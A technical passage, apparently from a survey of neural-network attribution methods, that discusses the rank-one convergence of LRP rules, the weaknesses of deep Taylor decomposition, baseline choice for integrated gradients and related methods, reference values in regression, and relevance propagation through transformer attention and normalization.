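Every layer shrinks the difference between the heatmaps to 40 per cent of its previous size, so after eight layers the matrix's columns are nearly identical. A matrix whose columns are all multiples of a single vector has rank one, and multiplying it by any relevance vector gives another multiple of that vector. Software usually rescales heatmaps before displaying them, which removes the remaining difference in size.

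Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, prove that the product of a sequence of non-negative matrices converges to a rank-one matrix under broad conditions. The theorem applies when the matrices approach a limit that has no column of zeros and no two orthogonal columns.

In the proof, the columns of the matrix nearest the input span a cone. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix replaces them with non-negative combinations of the same columns, which lie inside the cone. The conditions ensure that repeated multiplication shrinks the cone to a single direction. A negative entry can take a column outside the cone, so the proof doesn't guarantee that signed rules converge, although they may.

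The conditions also show where the problem is less severe. If each neuron passes its relevance to just one neuron below, the columns stay orthogonal and relevance does not mix. Convolutional layers mix only neighbouring positions, so they converge more slowly across the whole image than fully connected layers do. In ResNet-50, however, the last group of convolutional layers works on only a 7 × 7 grid, and a few 3 × 3 filters are enough to mix most of it.

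### Which methods failed

Sixt and colleagues tested VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network on 200 images each. They compared the heatmap for the correct class with the heatmap for a random class, using a similarity index that equals 1 for identical pictures. The index was very close to 1 for the methods that converge and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. In one example, the VGG-16 heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" looked the same.

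They also used a randomization test that Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018. The test replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the last layer and working back toward the input, and checks whether the heatmap changes. A heatmap that stays the same cannot explain what the randomized layers do.

A third test, which doesn't change the weights, propagates two random relevance vectors down from an upper layer and measures the angle between them. Convergence to rank one makes the vectors point in the same direction.

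| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Deep Taylor decomposition; αβ rule with α = 1, β = 0; Excitation Backprop, which uses the same rule | Failed, as the theorem predicts |
| αβ rule with α = 2, β = 1 | Failed, despite its negative entries |
| αβ rule with α = 5, β = 4 | Converged less on VGG-16, but gave noisy heatmaps |
| PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which estimate from data which part of a neuron's input is signal | Failed |
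| Guided backpropagation, deconvolution and RectGrad, which discard parts of the backward signal | Failed for a different reason |
| LRP-0 and DeepLIFT | Passed |

For the αβ rule with α = 1 and β = 0, convergence was almost complete even in the six-layer network, where the median cosine similarity between the two vectors was above 0.999999. This suggests that the problem is not limited to extremely deep networks.

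DeepLIFT provides the best evidence for the proposed cause. The version Sixt and colleagues tested tracks positive and negative relevance separately but lets each influence the other. When they removed this influence, DeepLIFT converged too.

Guided backpropagation fails because it applies a ReLU to the backward signal, which discards negative values. In the two-input network f, the signal that reaches ReLU(x2) is never positive. Sundararajan and colleagues show that x2 therefore scores zero at every input, even where raising it lowers the output.

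Integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and removal-based methods can fail in other ways, but they do not have the convergence problem, since they use ordinary gradients or only the model's outputs.

Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people noticed the problem earlier because most photographs in the standard collections show a single kind of object, so a heatmap that highlights the object looks right for the predicted class. The insensitivity may also do little harm in some applications. For example, signs of Alzheimer's disease in a brain scan are local and affect the whole brain, with little evidence against the disease, so the heatmap may only need to show low-level features.

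### Composite rules and contrasts between classes

Practitioners had already noticed that the heatmaps for different classes looked alike. Kohlbrenner and colleagues' composite rules, which keep negative relevance in the fully connected layers, are partly a response to this problem.

On VGG-16, Sixt and colleagues found that the composite helps with the coarse pattern but not with the detail. Its heatmaps changed when they randomized the weights, but the upper layers could only make whole areas stronger or weaker, because convergence began as soon as the αβ rule was applied. Sixt and Landgraf compare the result to a fixed heatmap whose brightness can be adjusted on a coarse grid, such as 8 × 8 squares. That may be enough to tell a cat from a dog elsewhere in the photograph, but not to show which details of the cat mattered.

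The composite did not solve the problem on ResNet-50, even at the coarse level. This network has only one fully connected layer, and below it an averaging layer passes the same gradient to every position. The αβ rule then has to preserve any difference between classes through dozens of convolutional layers.

Contrastive LRP subtracts a heatmap for all the other classes from the heatmap for the chosen class. This removes what the two heatmaps share and makes the small remaining difference visible, but it does not restore the information that the propagation lost. Contrastive Excitation Backprop uses negative weights only at the last layer, so adding more fully connected layers would make its heatmaps insensitive again.

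### A correct object and the wrong answer

Leila Arras, Ahmed Osman and Wojciech Samek offered a more serious reply with a test on CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes with questions about the objects in them. Because a computer drew the scenes, they knew exactly which pixels belonged to the object each question was about. The αβ rule with α = 1 and β = 0 highlighted the right objects particularly well. They suggested that the convergence problem might matter only for networks with very many layers.

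Sixt and Landgraf repeated the experiment with their own network, which answered 93.47 per cent of the questions correctly, close to the original's 93.3 per cent. They compared 1,000 heatmaps for the correct answer with heatmaps for a wrong answer of the same type, such as "sphere" instead of "cube". The heatmaps did not visibly change, but they highlighted other objects when the network was asked a different question about the same scene.

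The network's design explains both results. The network divides the picture into an 8 × 8 grid, forms all 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs of positions and attaches a representation of the question to each pair. The question therefore influences the neuron values in the layers that follow, and the rule uses these values to divide relevance. The choice of answer enters only at the top of the network, where the rule loses this information. A heatmap can therefore highlight the right object without showing why the network gave one answer rather than another.

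The retest is a somewhat weaker objection than it seems. If the question is about the shape of one object, evidence for "cube" and evidence against "sphere" come from the same pixels, so both heatmaps should highlight that object. A signed method could distinguish the two answers by giving the pixels opposite signs, but the z+ rule cannot give negative scores. The two studies are compatible because one tested whether the heatmap highlights the object and the other tested whether the heatmap depends on the answer.

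### How much randomization tests prove

Alexander Binder, Leander Weber and colleagues criticized tests that randomize a network from the top down in a 2023 paper. The design of these tests has two weaknesses. The lower layers keep their trained weights at first and still detect the same edges and textures, so even a faithful heatmap may keep some of its structure. A method that produced pure noise would also pass easily, because two noisy heatmaps have little in common.

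*Playing the Network Backward* reports that even with all of VGG-16's weights randomized, heatmaps from LRP-ε had a rank correlation of 0.341 with those from the trained network. Rank-one convergence is an unlikely cause, because LRP-ε closely resembles LRP-0, which does not converge this way. A more likely cause is that LRP-ε multiplies each score by the pixel's value, which randomizing the weights does not change.

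The objection to the z+ rule remains despite these weaknesses. The comparison between classes uses the trained network, the test with random relevance vectors does not change the weights, and the theorem needs no experiment. Passing a randomization test is weak evidence for a method, but the z+ rule's failure has an explanation that does not depend on that test.

*Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan, 2025) also writes LRP as a product of modified gradient matrices. It derives upper bounds on their singular values, which measure how much a matrix can stretch a vector. These bounds limit how large the scores can become. But convergence to rank one depends on the ratio of the largest singular value to the second largest, and an upper bound on each does not keep that ratio small.

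### Does the Taylor expansion determine the rules?

Sixt and Landgraf then looked for the source of the problem in deep Taylor decomposition. They analyzed the exact method, without the training-free model's simplifications, to see how the choice of roots affects the result.

A proof by induction shows that dividing the expansion into layers does not avoid the tiny linear regions of a deep network, as it was supposed to do. At the output, the relevance equals the network's output, so it has the same linear regions. One layer down, the relevance depends on the gradient of the relevance above, so a valid root must stay where that gradient is constant. By induction, the region for a valid root at any layer is no larger than the linear region of the part of the network above that layer.

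The next result concerns roots that stay fixed when the input changes slightly. Write a for the values that enter a layer and r(a) for the root. The relevance at that layer is a slope times the difference a − r(a). Finding the relevance one layer down requires the derivative of this product. In a ReLU network the slope is constant within a linear region, so only the difference contributes:

derivative of the relevance = slope · (1 − r′(a))

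If the root does not move, r′(a) is zero and the derivative is simply the slope. Repeating this at every layer multiplies the slopes together, and by the chain rule their product is the gradient of the whole network. When the relevance at the root is zero, the final scores are therefore

R_i = ∂f/∂x_i · (x_i − r_i)

When the root point is at the origin, deep Taylor decomposition is the same as gradient × input, so it relies on the noisy gradients its developers designed it to avoid.

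If the root does move, the term r′(a) enters the scores, and the theory barely restricts it. Consider the network

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) − 2)

at the input (2, 2), where the output is 2. For the outer neuron, choose the root (1, 1), which gives each hidden neuron a relevance of 1. If this root is fixed, the hidden relevances are x1 − 1 and x2 − 1, and expanding them gives the scores (1, 1).

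Now let the root be (a2 − 1, 3 − a2), where a2 is the value of the second hidden neuron. At the explained input this is still (1, 1), and the outer neuron's argument is still zero there for any a2. But the hidden relevances are now

- x1 − x2 + 1, with the gradient (1, −1)
- 2·x2 − 3, with the gradient (0, 2)

Expanding the first relevance at its root (2, 3) gives the scores (0, 1), and expanding the second at its root (2, 1.5) gives the same scores, for a total of (0, 2). All the roots are possible activations in the right linear region and the scores add up to the output, yet x2 receives all the credit even though the function is symmetric in the two inputs. Expanding the first relevance at (12, 13) instead would give a total of (−10, 12), although the outer root would then include a negative activation.

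Sixt and Landgraf conclude that deep Taylor decomposition can justify any explanation if its roots depend on the input. In practice, though, the training-free model treats the factor c_k as constant, never computes r′(a), and returns a definite answer for each rule. Their result still counts against the claim that the theory supports that answer over others. They also point out that the Shapley value follows from four axioms and that nobody has found a comparable set for deep Taylor decomposition.

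### Testing the roots

The training-free model could still be a good approximation if its roots stayed in the right linear region. To test this, Sixt and Landgraf computed the roots explicitly for a network with ten inputs, three layers of ten neurons and no positive biases. They drew 1,000 random inputs and compared the gradient at each root with the gradient at the input. Equal gradients are necessary but not sufficient for two points to lie in the same region.

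| Check, for LRP-γ with γ = 1 | Expected | Found |
|---|---|---|
| The root has the same gradient as the input | 100% | 38.70% |
| The root has the same network output as the input | 0% | 13.85% |

The other rules tested, LRP-0, w² and z+, also scored below 100 per cent on the first check. The second check matters because if the network gives the same output for the root as for the input, there is no difference to explain.

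The network had random, untrained weights, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often the problem occurs in practice. Sixt and Landgraf wanted only to show that the method can violate its own assumption, and one network is enough for that. They expect deeper networks to do worse because such networks have more linear regions.

Keeping the biases at or below zero, as Montavon and colleagues recommend, does not solve the problem. It guarantees that the output is zero at the origin, but the gradient there can also be zero, as in the two-input example. The origin then lies in a different linear region from any input with a positive output.

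Smooth activation functions such as softplus would remove the regions. However, each expansion would then add another order of derivatives. A network with n layers would need derivatives of order n, and nobody knows how such long chains of derivatives behave.

### Attempts to supply the missing constraint

*Playing the Network Backward* replaces the choice of roots with the rules of a two-player game. In an equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. The paper proves that one game, in which players decide at each neuron whether to stop or continue, has an equilibrium that gives the gradient. In another, they choose which connection to follow and receive a bonus for varying their choices. A parameter called the temperature sets the size of this bonus, and when it equals 1, the equilibrium gives the αβ rule for ReLU networks.

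This is an advance on deep Taylor decomposition, which derived only the case α = 1 and β = 0. Each equilibrium is unique apart from ties at neurons with zero activation, so fixing the game leaves no freedom like that of the moving root. But someone still has to choose the game, α and β. The paper acknowledges that the architecture does not determine a single game and that other games may give different insights.

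In the experiments on ViT-B/16, an image transformer, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1 with the other settings near their selected values reduced the share of the attribution on the object from 0.723 to 0.461. The researchers selected the settings by how well the heatmaps matched outlines of the objects on a separate set of images. This is a reasonable way to tune a method for finding objects, but it uses a measurement in place of the missing theoretical constraint, and it assumes that the network relies on the object.

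The game also partly answers the insensitivity objection. The players' strategies define a probability for every route through the network, and the heatmap records only where the routes end. When the researchers randomized the weights, the distribution of routes changed sharply even where the heatmap kept its structure. The cat-and-dog example shows how this is possible. Routes that start at "cat" always differ from routes that start at "dog", but after eight layers they reach the two inputs in almost equal proportions. The routes contain information about the class that is lost when they are added up, so *Playing the Network Backward* accepts that the heatmaps fail.

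Gibaru and Nyiri's entropy-based derivation also leaves the choice of reference open. Sixt and Landgraf saw no way to repair deep Taylor decomposition. They recommended methods whose results have a direct meaning, such as those that find which parts of the input one can delete without changing the output.

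## Choosing what the prediction is compared with

Every attribution method involves choosing what to compare the prediction with. In deep Taylor decomposition, this is the choice of roots. Scores that conserve the output divide up a difference between two outputs, so they explain why the model gave this output rather than another. Different comparisons give different scores, and more than one comparison can be sensible.

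Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, demonstrate this with a small network that estimates the global mean temperature from a map of one year's surface temperatures. They trained it to predict the average over many climate simulations, so it had to ignore temporary fluctuations such as El Niño. For a simulated map of 2022 it predicted 15.4°C, and they explained this prediction relative to each of four baselines.

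| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Difference to explain | Where the main scores fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | About 0°C | 15.4°C | Most of the globe between 55°S and 55°N |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | 1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | Northern Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

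The Himalayas help a great deal to explain why 2022 was warmer than the nineteenth century, but not why the planet is above freezing point. Integrated gradients and Deep SHAP, which approximates the Shapley value, gave almost identical maps whenever they shared a baseline, so the baseline mattered far more than the method. Mamalakis and colleagues warn that two methods can appear to disagree only because their baselines differ.

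They think a classifier needs only one baseline, because its classes already supply the contrast. They also think this baseline should contain no information about any class. Such a baseline is hard to find for photographs.

### Black pixels and missing information

Integrated gradients multiply the average gradient for each pixel by x_i − x'_i, the difference between the pixel's value in the input and in the baseline. If the baseline is a black image, this difference is zero for every black pixel, so the pixel scores zero however much it contributes to the prediction. Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises a blackbird, where the bird's black pixels would score zero. A baseline of another colour causes the same problem for pixels of that colour.

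A baseline value can also have a meaning in the data. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) describes a medical model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. Zero is therefore a poor baseline for representing an unknown level. A patient whose recorded level was zero would get a score of zero for blood sugar, even though that level would be fatal.

The article compares four replacements for the single colour, each with its own flaw:

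- The valid image farthest from the input differs from it at every pixel, but it still contains a lot of information about the original.
- A blurred copy barely changes pixels that resemble their neighbours, so the scores favour edges and fine texture.
- An image of uniform random noise matches some pixels by chance, and those pixels score close to zero.
- Gaussian noise added to the input has the same problem.

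In *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations*, Choi, Duplessis and Belongie (2025) altered ImageNet photographs to try to provoke such flaws. With a black baseline, the heatmap missed the dark hull of a boat. A blurred baseline failed on blurred photographs, and a noisy baseline gave neighbouring pixels of the same object very different scores when the photograph was also noisy.

### Averaging over many baselines

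A chance match between a pixel and its baseline matters less if we average over many baselines. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, call this method expected gradients. They draw the baselines x' from a distribution D, usually the training data, and the point α on the line uniformly between 0 and 1:

R_i = E[ (x_i − x'_i) · ∂f/∂x_i (x' + α(x − x')) ]

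Here E is the average over both draws. For each baseline the scores add up to f(x) − f(x'), so the averaged scores add up to

Σ R_i = f(x) − E[f(x')]

They therefore add up to the output minus the average baseline output. In the two-input example, suppose the baselines (0, 0) and (3, 0) are equally likely. Their outputs are 0 and 2, so the average baseline output is 1. For the input (3, 1), the first baseline gives the scores (1.5, −0.5) and the second gives (0, −1). The average of these scores is (0.75, −0.75), which adds up to zero because the output for (3, 1) is also 1.

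The formula is a single average, so each sample needs only one gradient and can use a new baseline and a new point on the line. Erion and colleagues use this to control a model's attributions during training, where one sample per training example is enough. Expected gradients scored better than integrated gradients on 17 of 18 measures of attribution quality, computed on synthetic data with correlated features. The consistency is statistically significant, but the gain is small, typically about 2 per cent.

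In a linear model, averaging over baselines still leaves a blind spot. The scores are w_i (x_i − E[x'_i]), the same as for a single baseline at the average. If half the baselines are black and half are white, black pixels can get nonzero scores, but mid-grey ones always get zero. With Gaussian noise centred on the input, the average baseline is the input itself, so every score tends to zero as more baselines are sampled. In a nonlinear network, the gradients differ from one baseline to the next, so the scores from different baselines need not cancel.

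Using real photographs as baselines has another drawback. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that expected gradients often overestimate the importance of irrelevant background. This is likely because a random photograph differs from the input in the background as much as in the object, so the factor x_i − x'_i is large in both places.

Averaging over baselines also changes what the scores explain. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), which concerns forecasts for bank stress tests and loan losses, points out that with a distribution of baselines, the scores explain the difference between a forecast and the expected forecast over that distribution. To find out why a forecast differs from the previous one, an analyst should use the previous run's inputs as the only baseline.

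### Baselines computed from the model

Choi and colleagues let the model determine the baseline, separately for each image. Their method, UNI, has three steps:

1. Take one training step in the wrong direction, changing the weights so that the model gets worse at classifying this image. This "unlearns" part of what the model uses to recognise it.
2. Search for a small change δ to the image such that the original model's output for x + δ matches the unlearned model's output for x.
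3. Use x + δ as the baseline for ordinary integrated gradients.

They compared UNI with integrated gradients on six image networks. The insertion test restores the highest-scoring pixels first and measures how fast the network's confidence recovers, so a higher score is better. UNI scored between 0.56 and 0.71, and integrated gradients between 0.21 and 0.38. In another test, they altered images slightly to disturb the heatmap without changing the prediction. With UNI, 35 to 41 per cent of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed the same, against 15 to 26 per cent for integrated gradients. In this test, two of the six networks have the same results as each other for every method, which looks like a copying error.

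UNI still requires someone to choose the size of the unlearning step and the length of δ, although Choi and colleagues say it removes all assumptions except the model's own. They set the length of δ at 0.25. If that change is spread evenly over the 150,528 colour values of a 224 × 224 photograph, each value changes by about 0.0006, which is too little to see. People construct adversarial examples by the same kind of search, so the baseline may contain the whole object and still get a different output. The scores then explain the effect of that tiny change rather than the effect of removing the object.

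Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, specify the output to compare with and use an algorithm to find the input. By default, the target output gives every class equal probability. Starting from the photograph, the algorithm changes the pixels in small steps so that the prediction moves towards this target along the shortest path in a standard geometry for probability distributions. It sums the gradients along the way. The scores add up to the difference between the output at the photograph and the output at the endpoint, even if the endpoint's prediction doesn't reach the target.

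The target can also be a tie between two classes, so that the attribution would explain why the network chose "cat" over "dog". But many images could produce the same probabilities, and the rules for each step determine which one the algorithm reaches. On six ImageNet networks, the method improved most clearly on one measure of quality and was competitive on the others.

### The reference inside a propagation rule

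LRP and gradient × input don't require the user to choose a baseline. Mamalakis and colleagues therefore describe both as using a zero baseline, so a feature with the value zero always scores zero.

LRP is more complicated, because in deep Taylor decomposition each rule compares a neuron with its own root. Higgs and colleagues describe LRP-γ this way in their review of geoscientific regression: it reaches the root by moving all of a neuron's inputs towards zero, with the positive contributors moving further. The root differs from neuron to neuron, so the method may not compare the prediction with any single input. People who choose a rule are therefore also choosing the reference, often without noticing.

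The meaning of zero also depends on how the developers prepared the data. Suppose a model's output rises by 3 for every degree, and the temperature is 20°C. Gradient × input gives the temperature a score of 60. If the same model takes its input in kelvins, with the bias adjusted to match, the score is about 879. If the developers first subtract an average of 18°C, the score is 6. All three models make the same predictions. Integrated gradients would give the same score in all three cases, provided the user converts the baseline too.

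Climate scientists often subtract the average from their data, so a baseline of zero represents average conditions, which is often a reasonable comparison. In the raw coordinates of the Lorenz-63 system, however, zero is an equilibrium that the system never reaches. An average can also be unrealistic, since the weather may never be average everywhere at once. Higgs and colleagues recommend choosing a baseline that suits the scientific question, such as a seasonal average or an earlier forecast, and reporting it with every attribution.

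The same reasoning applies to propagation rules. Weather often depends on a balance between opposing influences, so a rule that ignores negative contributions can distort an explanation. But that rule can suit a model of extreme rainfall, where the user mainly wants to know what raised the output.

### Reference values for prices and energies

Since a predicted price has no decision threshold, Letzgus and colleagues argue that the user should supply a reference value ỹ as part of the question, such as why an item costs $1,200 instead of its usual $1,000. If the scores add up to the $200 difference, they are also in dollars.

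Their example is an auction in which two people bid 1,100 and 900, and the item sells for the higher bid:

f(x1, x2) = max(x1, x2) = 1,100

Compared with a price of 0, both bidders deserve credit, since either bid alone would have brought in a substantial sum. The Shapley value gives them 650 and 450. If the seller would have refused any price below 1,000, the comparison should be with 1,000 instead. The gain to explain is then 100, and the first bidder earned all of it, because the second was unwilling to pay that much.

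Training a classifier to predict whether the price exceeds 1,000 instead wouldn't determine how much money each bidder contributed, because functions with different outputs can share that threshold. For example, P and P²/1,000 both cross 1,000 when the price P is 1,000, but at a price of 1,100 the first outputs 1,100 and the second outputs 1,210.

The function to explain is therefore

g(x) = f(x) − ỹ

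Subtracting a constant doesn't change the scores of removal-based or gradient-based methods if the baseline stays the same, because these methods use only differences and derivatives. With a baseline of (0, 0), the Shapley values are still 650 and 450. To explain the 100, the method needs a root of g, an input where the price is exactly 1,000.

There are many such roots, and the scores depend on which one is used. From the root (1000, 900), integrated gradients give the scores (100, 0). From (500, 1000), they give about (171, −71), because the second bid falls and the first rises from a lower starting point. Averaging over several roots reduces this dependence but takes more computation.

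Letzgus and colleagues also suggest clipping the function:

g⁺(x) = max(0, f(x) − ỹ)

This keeps (0, 0) as a root, and the Shapley value then gives (100, 0), the intuitive answer. Clipping works only if ỹ lies between 0 and the prediction, and the kink it adds can bias the scores.

For LRP, subtracting ỹ changes only the bias of the last neuron. One of the earlier networks for max(x1, x2) also computes the auction price:

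f = ½·ReLU(x1 + x2) + ½·ReLU(x1 − x2) + ½·ReLU(x2 − x1)

The hidden neurons have activations of 2,000, 200 and 0, and they contribute 1,000, 100 and 0 to the output. If the z+ rule divides the relevance in the lower layer, the bidders score 650 and 450. Changing the last bias to −1,000 doesn't affect the hidden activations or the weights. With LRP-0 at the top, the scores therefore stay at 650 and 450, and the bias absorbs −1,000, which is not attributed to either bidder.

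### Retraining and restructuring

Letzgus and colleagues offer two remedies. The first, retraining, fits a new network ĝ to the shifted function by minimising

Σ_n (ĝ(x_n) − g(x_n))²

over the training examples for which g(x_n) lies in a chosen range. They fix the bias of the last layer, since the network could otherwise learn the shift by changing that bias alone. The new network may rely on different features from the original, which could hide a flaw or introduce one. Each new reference value also requires more training.

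The second remedy, restructuring, rewrites the last layers without changing what they compute. It requires a ReLU layer followed by a linear layer with weights w_j and activations a_j. If we choose reference activations ã_j so that Σ ã_j w_j = ỹ, then

f(x) − ỹ = Σ_j (a_j − ã_j) w_j + b

The reference value is now spread over the neurons instead of being held in the bias. Letzgus and colleagues choose the ã_j by subtracting the same number t from every activation and replacing negative results with zero. They adjust t until the weighted sum of the ã_j equals ỹ. Subtracting the ã_j from the activations then removes most of the large activations, which represent coarse effects, and keeps more of the small ones.

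Each neuron now computes a ReLU minus a constant, which the usual LRP rules can't handle. But for ã ≥ 0,

ReLU(z) − ã = ReLU(z − ã) + ReLU(−z) − ReLU(ã − z)

If z is at least ã, the right side is z − ã. If z is between 0 and ã, only the last term is nonzero, and it equals −(ã − z), which is also z − ã. If z is negative, the last two terms give −z − (ã − z) = −ã. Three ordinary ReLU neurons can therefore replace each shifted one, and LRP can run as usual.

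In the auction, t is 100, so the reference activations are 1,900, 100 and 0. The first two neurons now contribute 50 each instead of 1,000 and 100. The z+ rule divides the first neuron's 50 in proportion to the bids and gives the second neuron's 50 to the first bidder.

| Method, reference value 1,000 | First bidder | Second bidder |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, clipped function | 100 | 0 |
| Shift: subtract 500 from each original LRP score | 150 | −50 |
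| Scaling: multiply the original LRP scores by 100/1,100 | 59 | 41 |
| LRP after restructuring | 77.5 | 22.5 |

Restructuring gets closer to the intended answer than scaling does, but it still attributes part of the prediction to the second bidder. The reference activations (2000, 0, 0) would also satisfy the equation and would give exactly (100, 0). The attribution therefore still depends on the choice of root point, now in the last hidden layer.

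### Tests on five datasets

Letzgus and colleagues tested both remedies on five datasets with 4 to 13 features, few enough to compute exact Shapley values. Three were synthetic: the maximum of eight numbers, a linear function, and a nonlinear benchmark called Friedman. The other two covered diabetes progression and Boston house prices. For each dataset they trained a network with 256 hidden neurons and used the Shapley values of the clipped function as the standard for comparison.

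The table gives the squared error, averaged over three reference values. Random scores with the correct total would give an error of 1.

| Dataset | Scaling | Retraining | Restructuring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Linear | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Friedman | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Diabetes | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Boston | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.39 |

Letzgus and colleagues report that, compared with scaling, the overall error was about 22 per cent lower with restructuring and 17 per cent lower with retraining. Shifting the scores usually did worse than random. Restructuring clearly beat retraining only on the Friedman and Boston data, but it needs no training. The remaining errors are substantial, and they measure disagreement with one definition of the Shapley value, so handling the reference value differently could change the results. Restructuring's advantage over scaling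 was larger in networks with only 20 hidden neurons. Letzgus and colleagues suggest that a large network spreads a coarse effect over many neurons, and that the method wrongly treats each neuron's small activation as a fine effect.

They also restructured a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. For a 96-year-old, nearly all facial features scored positive when the reference age was 10, but the scores were concentrated around the eyes when it was 80. The closer reference age gave a more specific explanation, though the researchers judged these heatmaps only by looking at them.

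They applied retraining to a network that predicts the energy needed to separate a molecule into its atoms. With a reference value of zero, much of the relevance went to the atoms themselves, which hid the differences between bonds. They changed the reference to the average energy per atom in molecules with only single bonds. The double bond and the aromatic ring in paracetamol then stood out, as a chemist would expect.

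The two networks were about equally accurate, with average errors of 0.017 and 0.015 electronvolts. But when the researchers stretched a carbon–oxygen bond in another molecule, the original network predicted an energy change of 1.45 electronvolts and the retrained one predicted 2.46. The training data contained only relaxed molecules, so training did not push the networks toward the same prediction for a stretched one. An explanation of the retrained network may therefore not hold for the original.

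## Attention and normalization: attribution in transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models and many image models, multiply activations together and divide them by quantities that depend on many activations. The derivations for ReLU networks don't cover either operation, so LRP needs new propagation rules. Integrated gradients need no new rules, but the line from baseline to input passes through points that don't correspond to any possible text.

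### Why the ReLU derivations fail

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token by a vector called its embedding. An attention head lets the tokens exchange information. It computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. The scaled dot product of token j's query and token i's key is a logit z_ji, and the softmax function turns the logits into positive weights that add up to 1:

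A_ji = exp(z_ji) / Σ_k exp(z_jk)

The head's output for token j is the weighted sum of the values, O_j = Σ_i A_ji V_i. A small network called the MLP then processes each token separately. Layer normalization, which comes before or after these steps, subtracts the mean of a token's activations and divides by their standard deviation:

y_i = (x_i − mean(x)) / √(Var(x) + ε)

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero.

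Gradient × input conserves the output of a bias-free ReLU network because scaling the input scales the output by the same factor. Normalization layers lack this property, since doubling the input x leaves the output almost unchanged. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) prove in *XAI for Transformers* that gradient × input passes only the fraction ε/(Var(x) + ε) of the relevance back through such a layer, where ε is the small constant added to the variance for numerical stability. With a variance of 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, that fraction is about one millionth.

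For example, the activations (3, 1) have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so they become (1, −1). Ignoring ε, every other pair with x1 > x2 also becomes (1, −1). If the network outputs the first normalized value, the gradient is therefore zero, and both activations score 0 although the output is 1.

Attention prevents gradient × input scores from summing to the output for a related reason. Without biases, doubling every embedding doubles the values but quadruples the logits, because the query and the key both double, so the attention weights change too. Ali and colleagues show that the resulting error depends on the covariance between the logits and the token vectors, which is rarely zero because the logits are computed from those vectors. In a transformer that classified handwritten digits, the sums of these scores were almost anticorrelated with the outputs they should have matched.

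### Holding the attention weights fixed

Ali and colleagues treat the attention weights as constants during the backward pass. Attention then becomes a linear layer, and LRP-0 divides the relevance among the values in proportion to A_ji V_i. They also treat the standard deviation as a constant, which reduces normalization to subtracting the mean and multiplying by a fixed number. To implement both changes, a programmer only has to stop the gradient at these two places and compute gradient × input. Later papers call the method conservative propagation, or CP-LRP.

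If a head gives two tokens the weights 0.75 and 0.25, and their values are 2 and −2, the output is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, so the values receive relevances of 1.5 and −0.5. In the normalization example, fixing the standard deviation at 1 makes the output (x1 − x2)/2, so the activations (3, 1) also receive relevances of 1.5 and −0.5, which again add up to the output.

These scores describe a network with frozen parts, which can behave differently from the real one. In the real network, setting x2 to 0 leaves the first normalized value at 1, so the score of −0.5 doesn't correspond to any change in that value. Queries and keys receive no relevance, so a word whose only role is to direct a head's attention to another word receives none from that head.

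To test the rules, Ali and colleagues started from a text of placeholder tokens, restored the most relevant words first and tracked the probability of the correct class. The table gives the area under the resulting probability curve for two collections of film reviews. A larger area is better.

| Method | SST-2, short texts | IMDB, long texts |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.664 | 0.673 |
| Gradient × input | 0.847 | 0.920 |
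| Attention rule only | 0.855 | 0.911 |
| Normalization rule only | 0.907 | 0.935 |
| Both rules | 0.908 | 0.939 |

Most of the improvement came from the normalization rule. Adding the attention rule to the normalization rule raised the result by at most 0.015 on each of the nine datasets. This makes sense because the gradient loses almost all relevance at every normalization layer, whereas its error in attention varies with the input.

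### AttnLRP: relevance for queries and keys

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, also propagate relevance through the attention weights. They derive the rule for a product x1·x2 from a Taylor expansion at the input. The derivatives with respect to x1 and x2 are x2 and x1, so each factor's term is x1·x2. Together the two terms are twice the output, and the expansion's constant term, −x1·x2, cancels the excess. Splitting the constant term equally leaves each factor with half the output, which is also its Shapley value when removed factors are set to zero. If the factors are 3 and 4, each receives 6 of the output of 12.

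Each attention output is a sum of products A_ji V_i, where A_ji is an attention weight and V_i is a value. AttnLRP first divides the relevance among these products in proportion to their size, as LRP-ε does, and then splits each product's share equally between the weight and the value.

The softmax needs a different treatment because it does not output zero when its inputs are zero. With N logits of zero, every weight is 1/N. Achtibat and colleagues therefore let a bias absorb part of the relevance. Their expansion at the input gives logit z_i the relevance

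R(z_i) = z_i · [R(A_i) − A_i · Σ_k R(A_k)]

The product rule then splits each logit's relevance equally between the query and the key.

In the example with weights 0.75 and 0.25, the logits could be 1.10 and 0. The products contribute 1.5 and −0.5, and the weights receive half of each, 0.75 and −0.25, for a total of 0.5. The first logit gets 1.10 · (0.75 − 0.75 · 0.5) ≈ 0.41, and the second gets nothing because its value is zero.

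| Recipient | Conservative propagation | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| First value | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Second value | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| Queries and keys | 0 | 0.41 |
| Softmax bias | 0 | 0.09 |

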